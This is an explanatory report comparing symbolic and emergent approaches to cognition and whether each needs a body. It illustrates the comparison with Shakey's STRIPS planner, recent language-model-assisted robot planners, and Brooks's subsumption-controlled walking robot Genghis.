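# Why emergent approaches to cognition need a body and symbolic systems do not

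## Two approaches to cognition and what each says about the body

Cognition covers perceiving, remembering, reasoning, anticipating events and deciding how to act. Since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers have taken two broad, competing approaches to explaining cognition and building machines that have it. Those who take the symbolic approach, also called cognitivism, hold that cognition is rule-governed computation over symbols that stand for things in the world. Any suitable machine can run such a computation, with or without a body. Those who take the emergent approach hold that cognition arises when a system organises itself while interacting with its environment. They treat the body and its shape as part of the explanation.

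If the symbolic approach is right, an engineer can write the reasoning program before choosing a robot, or without using one at all. If the emergent approach is right, the engineer has to choose the body first, because it determines what the system can learn.

Both approaches have roots in cybernetics, a movement of the 1940s and early 1950s whose members wanted a science of mind based on logic. The symbolic approach took shape in 1956, and artificial intelligence developed as its engineering branch. The emergent approach is less unified. Connectionists model cognition with networks of simple units loosely based on neurons. Dynamical systems theorists use equations that describe how a system and its surroundings change together over time. The strongest claim comes from the enactive account, which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela began to develop in the early 1970s. It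 holds that a system's own actions and bodily form determine what its world is like for it.

### Where they differ over the body

In *A Survey of Artificial Cognitive Systems* (2007), Vernon, Metta and Sandini compared the two approaches on twelve points, five of which concern the body. They had a stake in the comparison because their funding came through RobotCub, the European project that developed the iCub humanoid robot.

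| Point of contrast | Symbolic approach | Emergent approach |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding: what connects internal states to the world | A designer links symbols to what the system perceives, or the system learns the links. People can read the symbols. | The system builds up skills by acting. Its internal states have meaning only so far as they help it to keep going, and people cannot read them directly. |
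| Timing | The system need not keep pace with outside events. | The system runs in real time, in step with outside events. |
| Perception | Perception turns sensor data into a faithful description of the world. | Perception is a change in the system's state that keeps it stable when the environment disturbs it. |
| Action | Actions result from the processing of symbols. | Actions are disturbances of the environment by the system. |
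| Embodiment | A body is unnecessary in principle. | A body is necessary and forms part of the cognitive process. |

The entries on perception and action describe two different arrangements of parts. A symbolic system has a front end that turns sensor readings into symbols, a middle that reasons over the symbols, and a back end that turns the results into movement. The middle has no direct contact with the world, so somebody could type the symbols in at a keyboard and the reasoning would be the same. Researchers have built systems much like this, such as EPIC, a program for modelling how people carry out tasks. EPIC's visual processor does no pattern recognition, as Vernon and colleagues point out. It only reproduces the delay before information reaches working memory, typically 250 milliseconds for recognising a shape.

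An emergent system cannot be divided this way. The environment disturbs the system, the system adjusts, the adjustment disturbs the environment, and the cycle repeats. Maturana and Varela called this mutual influence structural coupling.

For an engineer, the most awkward constraint is that a system that learns through interaction can learn no faster than the interaction happens, however fast its processor. Vernon and colleagues reason that if the system has to anticipate events that unfold over hours, it will need at least hours to learn to do so. They also argue that no one can start such a system in an advanced state of learned behaviour, because it has to go through its own development. A symbolic system has neither limit, since its designer can install the knowledge at the start.

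The entry on embodiment applies less clearly to connectionist systems than to dynamical or enactive ones. Vernon and colleagues argue that dynamical systems need a body because they distinguish themselves from their surroundings by exploring them, and that enactive systems need one because they depend on structural coupling. They give no such argument for connectionist systems. They also cite Walter Freeman and Rafael Núñez's view that some neural networks process information in parallel but keep the original assumptions of the symbolic approach. So although a network trained on a fixed dataset comes from the emergent tradition, the claim that emergent systems need a body does not clearly apply to it.

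### The symbolic argument

The classic statement of the symbolic approach is Newell and Simon's (1975) Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that produces an evolving collection of symbol structures. Symbols are physical patterns that combine into larger structures called expressions, for instance by standing next to one another. The machine has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions.

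Two relations, designation and interpretation, make expressions useful to the system. An expression *designates* an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on the object. For example, an entry in a stock-control program designates a crate if the program can use the entry to have the crate moved or to reorder when the crate is empty. The system *interprets* an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process, as a computer does when it runs a stored instruction.

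According to Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis, being a machine of this kind is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action. It is necessary in the sense that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. It is sufficient in the sense that engineers could organise any large enough machine of this kind to show general intelligence. "General intelligent action" has the same scope as human action. In any real situation, the system can behave in a way that suits its ends and adapts to the demands of its environment, within some limits of speed and complexity.

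The word "physical" here means that such systems obey the laws of physics and that engineers can build them, using more than one technology. It does not imply a body in the sense at issue here, so an ordinary desktop computer qualifies.

Newell and Simon insisted that the hypothesis was an empirical claim that could be false. They cited twenty years of working programs as evidence that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence, and psychological research that modelled people's problem solving with symbol-manipulating programs as evidence that they are necessary. Most of the working programs dealt with puzzles, games, scheduling and simple induction, though they also mentioned work on vision and hand-eye coordination. But a written description of a chess position can include everything that matters to the game, so success at chess could not show whether a body contributes anything to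 cognition.

The hypothesis is based on functionalism, the thesis that what a mental process does, rather than what it is made of, determines which process it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with mouse traps, which may use a spring and metal bar, glue, boxes or poison, but are all mouse traps because they catch or kill mice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) applies the same reasoning to pain, which it describes as whatever state tends to be caused by bodily injury and to cause anxiety and wincing. Some kind of nerve activity may play that role in humans, while something made of silicon might play it in a Martian.

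Hilary Putnam gave the thesis an exact form in the 1960s. On his early version, a complete set of instructions specifies how a mind works, and each instruction has this pattern:

*If the machine is in state Sᵢ and receives input Iⱼ, it goes into state Sₖ and produces output Oₗ.*

The pattern includes inputs and outputs but leaves open what the machine is made of, so the same program can run on different hardware. Similarly, a mouse trap can be made of almost anything, but it must have some part or property that stops a mouse. Functionalism therefore allows a cognitive system to be made of different materials, but it does not follow from functionalism alone that the system can do without a body. To reach that conclusion, a defender of the symbolic approach has to add that the inputs can arrive as ready-made descriptions.

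1. Cognition is computation over symbols.
2. Which computation a system performs does not depend on the machine that performs it.
3. A designer can describe in advance the part of the world with which the system will have to deal.
4. Therefore a body is optional. A system may use one to gather information and carry out decisions, but its cognition does not require it.

The independence of computation from the machine is a matter of definition. To say that two machines perform the same computation is already to set aside what they consist of. (Whether a given machine performs it fast enough is a practical question, and for a robot catching a ball it is an important one.)

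The claim that cognition is computation can be tested, at least in the form Newell and Simon gave it. But Dove (2021), in *Embodied Cognition*, remarks that many cognitive scientists would happily identify cognition with computation and give little thought to alternatives. Doing so turns a hypothesis into a definition, which no experiment can count against.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about advance description, which can also be tested. Vernon and Furlong, in *Philosophical Foundations of AI*, argue that a programmer's descriptions build the programmer's own assumptions into the system and so limit how far it can adapt. Vernon and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what a system senses and any interpretation it can give, which widens as the system moves further from the conditions its designer had in mind. Engineers usually fill the gap with more hand-written knowledge,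 which works until the system meets another situation they didn't anticipate. A system might instead learn its descriptions from data, but Vernon and Furlong answer that symbolic systems with learning components still rest on a framework the designer chose. That was a fair account of such systems in 2007, but it does not prove that they had to be built that way.

### The emergent argument

The emergent argument starts from a different account of what cognition is for. According to Vernon and colleagues, emergent approaches treat cognition as the process by which an autonomous system becomes viable and effective in its environment. "Autonomous" here means that the system contributes to its own persistence.

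1. Cognition is the process by which an autonomous system becomes, and stays, effective in its environment.
2. What such a system knows consists of regularities in its own interaction with that environment.
3. The system's body fixes which interactions are possible.
4. Therefore a cognitive system needs a body, and the shape of the body matters to what the system can know.

The opening statement is a definition, but the account of knowledge makes a claim about the world, which a robot described by Vernon and colleagues illustrates. The robot had no prior information about what objects look like. It poked things and treated whatever moved with the poke, other than its own arm, as an object. It then learned which direction things tended to roll when it pulled them in, pushed them away, backslapped them or tapped them from the side. All it knew about rolling was what happened when it used these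 four gestures. When shown an object that a person had just pushed, it could choose the gesture most likely to reproduce the motion.

Mathematical work on sensing and movement offers more general support. It shows that an organism can in principle work out the number of dimensions of the space around it, and facts about its own body, from the way its sensory data depend on its motor commands, without a prior model of the space or its body. This result removes one reason to think that a designer must supply a description of the world. It does not settle whether a designer could still supply one, or whether a system could learn the same regularities from a record of someone else's movements.

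It is close to a truism that a body determines which interactions are possible, since a robot without an arm cannot poke things. But two quite different bodies might give rise to practically the same regularities, in which case the shape of the body would matter in theory but hardly at all in practice. Only experiments can settle how much it matters.

A larger difficulty is that the conclusion may be true only by definition. Vernon and colleagues write that emergent systems "by definition, must be embodied", and Vernon and Furlong likewise describe enactive approaches as "intrinsically embodied". If the claim is only a definition, it can't be refuted, but it is also uninformative. Even a program with no body that could do everything a person can do by thinking would not refute it, because the claim's defenders would decline to call the program an emergent system.

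A substantive comparison of the two approaches needs a description of cognition that does not presuppose either one. Vernon and colleagues offer a good candidate on their first page, before they introduce the two approaches. They describe a cognitive system as one that can function effectively in circumstances its designers did not plan for. Under this description, the emergent claim becomes a prediction that could be false. It predicts that systems that have gained their knowledge through their own bodily interaction will cope with unplanned circumstances, and that systems without such a history will cope much less well or not at all.

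The prediction that an emergent system needs a body has a stronger and a weaker version. In the stronger version, the system needs its body all the time. In the weaker one, which Vernon and colleagues report from Gösta Granlund's work on machine vision, it needs a body at least while it is learning. Their own account of anticipation is compatible with the weaker version. An emergent system can rehearse events internally, without moving or waiting for them to happen, but it draws the material for these rehearsals from earlier interaction with the world.

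In 2007 the evidence favoured neither side. Vernon and colleagues judged symbolic systems more advanced than emergent ones but brittle, meaning that they worked badly outside narrow, well-defined problems. Emergent systems should in theory have been less brittle, but researchers had very little ability to build them. The philosopher Andy Clark had also objected that the behaviours dynamical theorists explained best, such as coordinating movement with vision, made little demand on higher reasoning. Explaining those behaviours therefore could not show that reasoning works in the same way.

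The two conclusions also require different evidence to overturn them. The symbolic conclusion is only that a body is optional, so a robot that performs well with a body does not contradict it. A critic would have to find a kind of competence that no amount of description can supply. The emergent conclusion is that a body is necessary, so one clear case of broad competence in a system that never had a body would refute it.

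### How much of a body?

This report has not yet defined "body", and doing so is difficult. Riegler (2002), in *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, complained that nobody seemed able to define embodiment without including trivial cases. Ziemke (2001), in *Are Robots Embodied?*, sorted the definitions then in use into five grades.

The loosest sense of embodiment is *structural coupling*. A system is embodied in an environment if, whenever both exist, some possible states of each can disturb the other. A granite outcrop on the Antarctic tundra is embodied in this sense, because the wind acts on the rock and the rock alters the flow of the wind. So is a software agent that exchanges signals with a computer network.

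*Historical embodiment* also requires that the system's present fit with its environment result from earlier interaction, so that it gained its competence in the environment where it developed. Living things meet this condition, and so can a computer program, provided it organised itself and nobody explicitly designed it.

*Physical embodiment* requires a material body. This excludes software agents but again includes the granite, along with tables and chairs. A stricter version, which Ziemke takes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, requires sensors and motors that connect the system to the world. A wheeled robot with a camera would qualify. Ziemke did not make this a separate grade, because he found it hard to say exactly how sensors and motors differ from other channels of influence.

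*Organismoid embodiment* requires a body that resembles a living one in its form or in its ways of sensing and moving. The resemblance can be slight. Researchers fitted Khepera, a small wheeled robot, with two microphones set as far apart as a cricket's ears. The robot otherwise looked nothing like a cricket, but the spacing reduced the processing it needed to respond to particular sound frequencies. Cog, a robot with a humanoid head, arms and torso, is a far more elaborate example.

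Only living bodies have *organismic embodiment*. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll contrasted a watch, whose maker produces the parts and then assembles them, with an animal, which starts as a single cell and grows its own parts. Ziemke adds that a living thing adapts to serve its own needs. When a robot adapts, a designer decides what counts as success.

Some grades of embodiment imply others, but they do not all fall into a single order. Physical and historical embodiment both imply structural coupling, but a system can have either without the other. Organismoid embodiment implies physical embodiment, and organismic embodiment implies both organismoid and historical embodiment. In *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, Ziemke (2003) later added social embodiment, the role of posture, gesture and facial expression in interaction between people, which overlaps with the other five.

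Vernon and colleagues say that a developing cognitive system needs structural coupling "at the very least", and probably an organismoid body if its understanding is to match that of humans. Structural coupling is too low a minimum, because granite has it and knows nothing. The emergent argument requires both historical and physical embodiment. The system needs historical embodiment if knowledge consists of regularities in its own past interaction, and it needs physical embodiment in the strict version, with sensors and motors, if a body is to determine which interactions are possible. The argument requires an organismoid body only when the aim is cognition of a human or animal kind. Even then the case is incomplete, because Ziemke concedes that he has given no argument for why the narrower grades of embodiment should allow a substantially different kind of cognition.

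Read strictly, the word "autonomous" in the emergent definition of cognition requires organismic embodiment. Maturana and Varela were thinking of living things that continually produce their own components, and Ziemke concludes that robots built with the technology of the time fall short of that autonomy. On this reading, no such robot is a cognitive system, whatever its shape, and the emergent approach has little to offer a robot designer. A usable definition has to require less autonomy, letting a designer set the goal as long as the system finds out for itself how its body can reach it.

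In *Glamour muscles*, Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) deny that choosing actions in physical space differs in principle from choosing them in a more abstract space, such as that of language. If they are right, a program with a long history of acting in a world of text could meet nearly all the requirements of the emergent argument without having a body. The argument would then depend mainly on historical embodiment, and physical embodiment would be one of several ways to get it.

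### Four questions for any system

Researchers can use a robot without taking the emergent approach. Ziemke observed that many roboticists who spoke of embodiment still separated hardware from software and treated the body as the control program's interface to the world, much as the symbolic approach does. Whether a system fits the emergent approach depends on what its body contributes, and four questions help to determine this.

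1. *Could the system do its work with no body?* On the symbolic approach the answer is yes, as long as somebody supplies the descriptions that sensors would otherwise provide. On the emergent approach it is no. The answer may differ between the period in which the system learns and the period in which it uses what it has learned, so one has to ask about each.

2. *Could it move to another body unchanged?* If the body is only an interface, a new body should require new drivers for the sensors and motors and nothing else. If the system's knowledge consists of regularities in its own interaction, a different body should make part of that knowledge wrong, and the system should have to learn again. The amount of relearning gives a rough measure of how far the knowledge depended on the old body.

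3. *Must it act for itself in order to learn?* A symbolic system can receive its knowledge from a designer or from records of what others have done. The emergent account predicts that second-hand experience will leave gaps, because the learner never finds out what its own movements would have changed.

4. *Does the shape of the body do part of the work?* In the Khepera robot it did, since the distance between the microphones replaced some of the computation. A defender of the symbolic approach can accept such cases as good engineering and say, as the critics whom Dove reports do, that the body merely influences cognition and is no part of it. The question still has a practical side that does not wait on that dispute: change the shape, leave the program alone, and measure how much of the performance goes.

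## Shakey: a symbolic planner in a robot body

Between 1966 and 1972, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built and programmed Shakey, a wheeled robot that found its way between rooms and pushed boxes. It planned its actions using a program that reasoned in formal logic, so it is an example of a symbolic system working through a body.

*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the central parts of the project's technical reports, including the ground rules of 1966. The team would keep the hardware simple, control the vehicle from a large stationary computer, and do no extensive research on visual pattern recognition. They considered the mechanics of limbs and delicate grasping irrelevant, because programming even a very simple vehicle raised hard problems in artificial intelligence. These rules make sense only if the reasoning depends little on the body.

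### The vehicle and its rooms

Shakey's platform was 3 feet long and 2 feet wide, with a driven wheel on either side and a castor at the front and back. A head about 4 feet above the floor carried a television camera and an optical range finder. Seven touch sensors, which the team called catwhiskers, detected bumps, and a bar at the front detected contact with whatever the robot was pushing. The second and more capable version, completed in 1971, received its commands by radio from a PDP-10 computer.

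The team designed Shakey's surroundings to suit its sensors. The boxes and wedges had flat faces in plain colours. Some faces were black at first, for contrast, but black reflected too little light to the range finder. The team changed them to red, which looked dark to the camera but reflected enough light for the range finder. Overhead fluorescent lights kept shadows to a minimum, and a dark moulding marked the line where the walls met the floor.

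The software followed a design usually called sense-plan-act, which Hoffmann and Patni (2025) call sense-think-act in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*. Vision routines turned pictures into statements in a world model, a list of logical formulas about rooms, doors, objects and the robot. Each routine had one narrow job, such as checking whether a path was clear. A planner called STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver) used the formulas to find a sequence of actions. An executive program, PLANEX, then started the action routines that drove the motors.

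### A STRIPS problem worked through

In *STRIPS*, Fikes and Nilsson (1971) distinguished an action routine, which makes the robot move, from an operator, which describes the action for the planner. An operator has preconditions that must hold before the action, a delete list of statements that may stop being true, and an add list of statements that become true.

In an example that Nilsson reprints, a robot in room R1 has to fetch a box from room R2. The planner starts with these facts:

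- INROOM(ROBOT, R1)
- INROOM(BOX1, R2)
- BOX(BOX1)
- CONNECTS(D1, R1, R2)
- CONNECTS(D2, R2, R3)
- a general rule that a door connecting one room to another also connects the second to the first

The goal is that some object is a box and is in R1. There are two operators:

| | GOTHRU(door, from, to) | PUSHTHRU(object, door, from, to) |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The robot goes through the door. | The robot pushes the object through the door. |
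| Preconditions | INROOM(ROBOT, from); CONNECTS(door, from, to) | INROOM(object, from); INROOM(ROBOT, from); CONNECTS(door, from, to) |
| Delete list | INROOM(ROBOT, any room) | INROOM(ROBOT, any room); INROOM(object, any room) |
| Add list | INROOM(ROBOT, to) | INROOM(ROBOT, to); INROOM(object, to) |

STRIPS works backwards from the goal.

1. A theorem prover checks whether the goal follows from the starting facts. It does not, because the only box is in R2. The proof would go through if INROOM(BOX1, R1) were true.
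2. STRIPS searches the add lists for an operator that supplies this statement and finds PUSHTHRU, with BOX1 as the object and R1 as the destination. The preconditions become a subgoal: the box and the robot must be in the same room, and a door must connect that room to R1.
3. The box is in R2, and D1 connects R2 to R1. The only missing statement is INROOM(ROBOT, R2).
4. GOTHRU supplies it. The preconditions of GOTHRU already hold, since the robot is in R1 and D1 leads to R2.
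5. STRIPS applies GOTHRU to the starting facts and gets a new list of facts, in which the preconditions of PUSHTHRU hold. It applies PUSHTHRU, and the goal follows from the result.

The finished plan is GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2), then PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1). The facts change as follows:

| | At the start | After GOTHRU | After PUSHTHRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | INROOM(ROBOT, R1) | INROOM(ROBOT, R2) | INROOM(ROBOT, R1) |
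| Box | INROOM(BOX1, R2) | INROOM(BOX1, R2) | INROOM(BOX1, R1) |
| Doors and the general rule | as listed | unchanged | unchanged |

In larger problems, several operators may supply a missing statement. STRIPS then treats them as branches of a search tree and uses rules of thumb to choose which branch to extend.

This calculation involves no motor or camera, so anyone can repeat it with pencil and paper and get the same plan, with or without a robot to carry it out. Fikes and Nilsson also gave STRIPS the task of turning on a light switch high on a wall. After 113 seconds of computing, the program produced a six-step plan: go to a box, climb onto it, climb off, push it to the switch, climb on again and turn on the light. (The first climb is a useless by-product of the search method.) The plan was valid, although Fikes and Nilsson note that Shakey could neither climb boxes nor operate switches,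 and nobody had built a robot that could carry it out.

### What the operators assume about the body

The planning method doesn't depend on the body, but the knowledge in the operators does. The simplified PUSHTHRU operator shows how much depends on what the designer writes down. Its preconditions require only that the object be in the same room as the robot. The robot itself meets that condition, so by these rules it could push itself through the door. The pushing operators in Shakey's working system avoided this by also requiring that the object be marked PUSHABLE.

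Those operators described what this vehicle could do. To go through a door, Shakey had to be next to it, and no object could be blocking the door on either side. To push a box, Shakey needed a path as wide as the box or the robot, whichever was wider, and enough space to get behind the box.

The action routines contained still more knowledge of the body. The pushing routine drove Shakey to a spot behind the box, then forward until a front catwhisker touched it. A reflex normally stopped the robot whenever a catwhisker touched something, so the routine had to switch that reflex off before pushing. Afterwards the robot backed up 2 feet to free its catwhiskers. The plan represented this whole sequence as one operator.

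If an engineer had replaced Shakey with a robot that could lift boxes, the search program could have stayed the same. The engineer would have had to write new routines for the arm and new operators to describe them, since a robot that lifts a box does not need space behind the box. These changes go beyond new drivers, but a person who understood the new body could write them before the robot moved, without the relearning that the emergent account predicts.

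Shakey did learn in one respect. Its planner, STRIPS, replaced the particular doors, rooms and boxes in a finished plan with variables, stored the result and used parts of it in later plans. STRIPS worked from its proof that the plan would succeed, so Shakey could learn from a plan without moving first.

### Carrying out a plan

A valid plan can still fail when a robot carries it out, because wheels slip and doors turn out to be blocked. After each action, PLANEX compared the current world model with the conditions for the rest of the plan. It started with the conditions nearest the goal, so it could skip a step that had become unnecessary by chance or repeat one that had failed. It ignored facts irrelevant to the goal.

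The team designed an experiment to test this, and later carried it out and filmed it. The world model contained 170 formulas describing seven rooms (including the hallway) and three boxes. An operator typed an instruction in English to block a door with one of the boxes. STRIPS planned a route through a room whose contents were unknown to the system. While Shakey was in that room, the experimenters put another box in front of the next door on its route.

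A vision routine found the path blocked, and another routine measured the obstacle, named it BOX3 and entered it in the model. PLANEX then found that the stored plan would still work if different doors and a different room were filled in, and Shakey went round the other way. PLANEX would have called STRIPS for a new plan only if no part of the old one had fitted.

Shakey also had to track its own position. The model included an estimate of the error in the robot's location, which grew with every movement. When the estimate passed a limit, Shakey took a picture of a landmark, such as a doorjamb, and corrected its position. All this was slow. According to Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998), Shakey could form and carry out a plan over a period of hours "on a very good day".

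### The frame problem

Hoffmann and Patni name the frame problem and the symbol grounding problem as the most serious difficulties for robots of this design. In its original, logical form, the frame problem is how to state what an action leaves unchanged. If the robot goes from R1 to R2, logic alone does not establish that the box is still where it was. A designer would need an extra axiom saying that going through doors does not move boxes, and similar axioms for every other kind of fact that each action leaves unchanged.

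Cordell Green's earlier planner relied entirely on theorem proving, and Fikes and Nilsson report that the frame problem kept it from solving nontrivial problems. It could not work out how to gather three boxes in one place, a task STRIPS solved in four steps.

STRIPS avoids the extra axioms by assuming that every statement stays true after an action unless it is on the action's delete list. This can leave false statements in the model when one statement depends on another. If Shakey rolls away from a box, its recorded position changes, but the statement that Shakey is next to the box may remain. The team therefore had the action routines update only a fixed set of basic statements, such as positions. The system stored every other statement with a record of the basic statements it depended on, and deleted it if any of those were removed.

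This answer works only for effects that a designer has foreseen. If a lamp stands on a box and the robot uses PUSHTHRU to move the box from R2 into R1, the lamp's location in the model remains R2 unless somebody has written a rule about things on top of boxes.

The assumption also does not cover changes the robot did not cause, such as the arrival of BOX3. Hoffmann and Patni use "frame problem" in this wider sense, for the difficulty of keeping a model consistent with the world. Symbolic systems respond by looking again and replanning, and Hoffmann and Patni find the same approach in recent robots that plan with language models. But a robot cannot check everything, so something has to determine where it looks. Shakey's designers decided this in advance by stating in the model that only one room could contain unknown objects.

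### The symbol grounding problem

The symbol grounding problem is the question of what makes BOX1 stand for a box. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who named the problem in 1990, compared a purely symbolic system to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more signs that the person cannot understand. The comparison fits STRIPS, because if somebody replaced BOX1 with G17 throughout, the program would produce the same plan with G17 in place of BOX1.

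A defender of the symbolic approach can answer that, by Newell and Simon's test, a symbol designates an object if the system can use the symbol in dealing with that object. BOX3 passes this test because the camera led to its entry in the model, the entry changed Shakey's route, and in a second task the team had Shakey push the box away. The symbol for the light switch had no such connection to any switch. So even on the symbolic account, symbols for physical things need some link to those things, but a fixed camera or a person at a keyboard could provide it, and either is far less than a body of a particular shape.

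The harder issue is how good such links are. When Shakey's vision routine found a new object, it entered the object as pushable, an assumption the team called perhaps optimistic. The robot that learned about rolling by poking things got the corresponding knowledge from trying. A symbolic designer could add a test push to Shakey's routines. But whether a box is pushable depends on the robot as well as the box, so the test would tie the symbol to Shakey's motors and weight.

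Hoffmann and Patni conclude that the early hopes of controlling robots by theorem proving never really materialised. Rodney Brooks went further, concluding that robots would do better without a central world model. Others kept the planner and worked to improve its links to the world, and much recent work does the same.

### Planners in the robots of 2025 and 2026

STRIPS remained influential after the Shakey project ended. Fikes and Nilsson later recalled that, for many years, researchers on automatic planning often built on its way of representing problems. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard notation for describing planning problems to a computer, still uses STRIPS's preconditions and effects. The biggest change is in where the descriptions come from. Vision-language models, neural networks trained on images and text, can now write much of what Shakey's team wrote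 by hand.

Ye, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *UniPlan*, apply this to a problem much like Shakey's, in which a robot has to move objects between rooms with doors. A vision-language model lists the objects and their states from stored pictures of the relevant places, and a conventional planner then finds the actions. The vision-language model is instructed not to write any statements about the robot. Ordinary software adds these, including the robot's location and, for example, the fact that it has a left hand. To plan for two arms instead of one, the system specifies a hand in the operators for picking up and holding, and the planner works out which hand is free. The body is therefore a separate part of the problem description, which an engineer can change without changing the search program.

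The operators are harder to obtain. Kamale and Berenson (2026), in *PDDL-ART*, point out that hand-written descriptions need updating whenever the robot's capabilities change. In their system, a vision-language model writes the operators from one demonstration of the task and a list of action names. The system then executes the resulting plan and returns any failures to the model for correction, such as an attempt to pick up an apple with a full gripper. In simulated engine maintenance and household tasks, it succeeded 93.3% of the time, against 78.3% for a vision-language model that planned by itself. The body has a larger role here than in STRIPS, because part of the description comes from trying out plans with it.

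Shakey's model recorded a statement as true or left it out. In *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026), a vision-language model instead uses images to give each statement a probability, and the planner considers several possible starting states. On a simulated household robot, this method had the highest success rate in every group of tasks and called the planner fewer times than the two methods it was compared with.

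Planners also compete with vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared these models with a system that combined PDDL planning with learned control of movement. The robot had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack piece by piece under strict rules. According to Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance*, the planning system succeeded 95% of the time and the standard models 34%. On a harder version that neither had met in training, the planning system succeeded 78% of the time and the standard models failed every attempt. The puzzle suits a planner unusually well because a few rules describe it completely. The result therefore supports symbolic planning for tasks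 with that kind of structure, but it is weak evidence about less structured ones, such as clearing a kitchen table.

A test on a physical service robot, reported in *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026), shows that the difficulty now lies in carrying out plans. The planner was a series of language-model calls rather than a descendant of STRIPS, but the robot still had separate components for perception, planning and navigation. It worked in an area with four rooms and 14 furniture locations. All ten plans were correct, but the robot fully completed only six of the tasks. In some of the failures it did not recognise an object or a person. In another, small errors in its estimated position built up until it stopped in the wrong place and began the next step from there. Shakey's team had tried to control this kind of error with pictures of doorjambs.

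## Brooks's insect-like robots: behaviour without a world model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought that robots like Shakey were slow and fragile because they depended on a central world model. In *A Talk by Rodney Brooks*, he recalled that the few mobile robots of the time were programmed on the assumption that nothing around them moved. They sensed, computed for 15 minutes, moved a couple of feet and started again. On the day his group first switched on its own robot, the robot wandered about without hitting anything and avoided people who walked up to it.

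Brooks published the method behind this robot, the subsumption architecture, in 1986. It divides control by behaviour, so each layer of the program connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles. To give the robot a new ability, the designer adds a layer on top of those that already work. Shakey's designers had instead divided control by function, into perception, planning and execution, and none of these parts could run the robot alone.

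### How one layer overrides another

A layer is a network of small control units, which Brooks called augmented finite state machines. Each unit is always in one of a few states and has timers and registers that hold values. It can change state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. Units share no memory and communicate only by sending short messages along fixed wires.

A new layer affects an older one by tapping into its wires, in one of three ways:

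- *Inhibition:* while the new unit keeps sending messages, nothing gets through on the old wire.
- *Suppression:* the new unit's messages replace those on the old wire, and the receiving unit handles them as if they came from the original sender.
- *Defaulting:* the old wire has priority, and the new unit's messages get through only when the old wire is silent.

An inhibiting or suppressing message blocks the wire for two clock ticks, or 0.08 seconds on the walking robot. The overriding unit therefore has to keep sending messages. When it stops, the older layer, which the designer never has to alter, takes over again.

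### Genghis, stage by stage

*A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (Brooks, 1989) describes a six-legged robot about 35 centimetres long and weighing about a kilogram. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) calls it Genghis. Each rigid leg had one motor to swing it forwards and backwards and another to raise and lower it.

The robot had 22 sensors: a crude force sensor on each of the 12 motors, six forward-facing infrared sensors, two whiskers, and two inclinometers to measure pitch and roll. (The 1990 paper lists only one inclinometer.) Its four small processors had about 1 kilobyte of working memory and 10 kilobytes of program memory between them.

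The finished network had 57 control units. Brooks added them in eight stages, each of which left a working robot.

| Stage | Units added (total) | What they sense | What they drive | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 12 (12) | Nothing | Both motors of each leg, held at set positions | Stands up when switched on |
| Simple walking | 20 (32) | Nothing; they use the positions last commanded | The lifting, swinging and lowering of each leg | Walks, but pitches and rolls over obstacles |
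| Force balancing | 12 (44) | Force on the lifting motors | A small lift of any leg under too much load | Stays steadier on rough ground |
| Leg lifting | 6 (50) | Force on the swing motors | A higher lift on that leg's next step | Climbs over higher obstacles |
| Whiskers | 2 (52) | Contact with the whiskers | A higher lift of the front legs | Raises its front legs before they hit an obstacle |
| Pitch stabilisation | 2 (54) | Forward and backward tilt | Inhibition of force balancing during steep tilts | Sags less when it tips |
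| Prowling | 2 (56) | Infrared signs of movement | Inhibition of the leg-lifting triggers when nothing moves | Waits until somebody walks by, then moves forward a little |
| Steered prowling | 1 (57) | Direction of the infrared activity | A shorter backward stroke for the legs on that side | Follows a slowly walking person |

Simple walking works as follows:

1. A sequencing unit sends a trigger message to a leg.
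2. A unit on that leg suppresses the messages that normally hold the leg down, and the leg rises.
3. Another unit on the same leg responds to the raised position by swinging the leg forward.
4. A single balancing unit adds up the swing positions of all six legs, counting forward as positive and backward as negative. The sum is now above zero, so the unit sends out a message to move back slightly. Suppression keeps this message from the raised leg. The legs on the ground push back, and the robot moves forward.
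5. The leg comes down, and the sequence continues with another leg.

If the raised leg swings forward by 25 degrees, the sum of the leg angles returns to zero once the other five legs have each moved back by 5 degrees. No unit contains an instruction to move the body forward. The sequencing unit can trigger three legs together every 1.2 seconds or one leg every 0.4 seconds, and replacing this unit is enough to change the gait.

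Brooks measured how much some of the later stages steadied the robot as it crossed a flat surface with one obstacle 5 centimetres high. Force balancing reduced the standard deviation of the pitch readings from 3.592 to 2.325. But when the robot tipped, the legs at the lower end carried more weight, so force balancing lifted them and the robot tipped further. Pitch stabilisation corrected this and reduced the standard deviation to 1.921, a little over half its original value. The added layers therefore helped, but Brooks did not run a centrally controlled robot over the same obstacle, so the test does not show that a world model would have done worse.

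### What the body contributes

The first 32 units respond to commanded positions instead of measured ones, so they would send the same messages if somebody unplugged the motors. From force balancing onwards, the body and the ground affect what happens next. Whether a leg lifts depends on the load it carries, which depends on where the other legs have just landed.

The network would need changes to work on a different body, because it was designed for six legs with two motors each. Brooks's group was already building a successor, Attila, with three degrees of freedom in each leg, but he did not report how much of the network it could reuse. Genghis's six legs also made control easier. The robot could lift three and stand on the triangle formed by the others, so it did not need to balance actively between steps.

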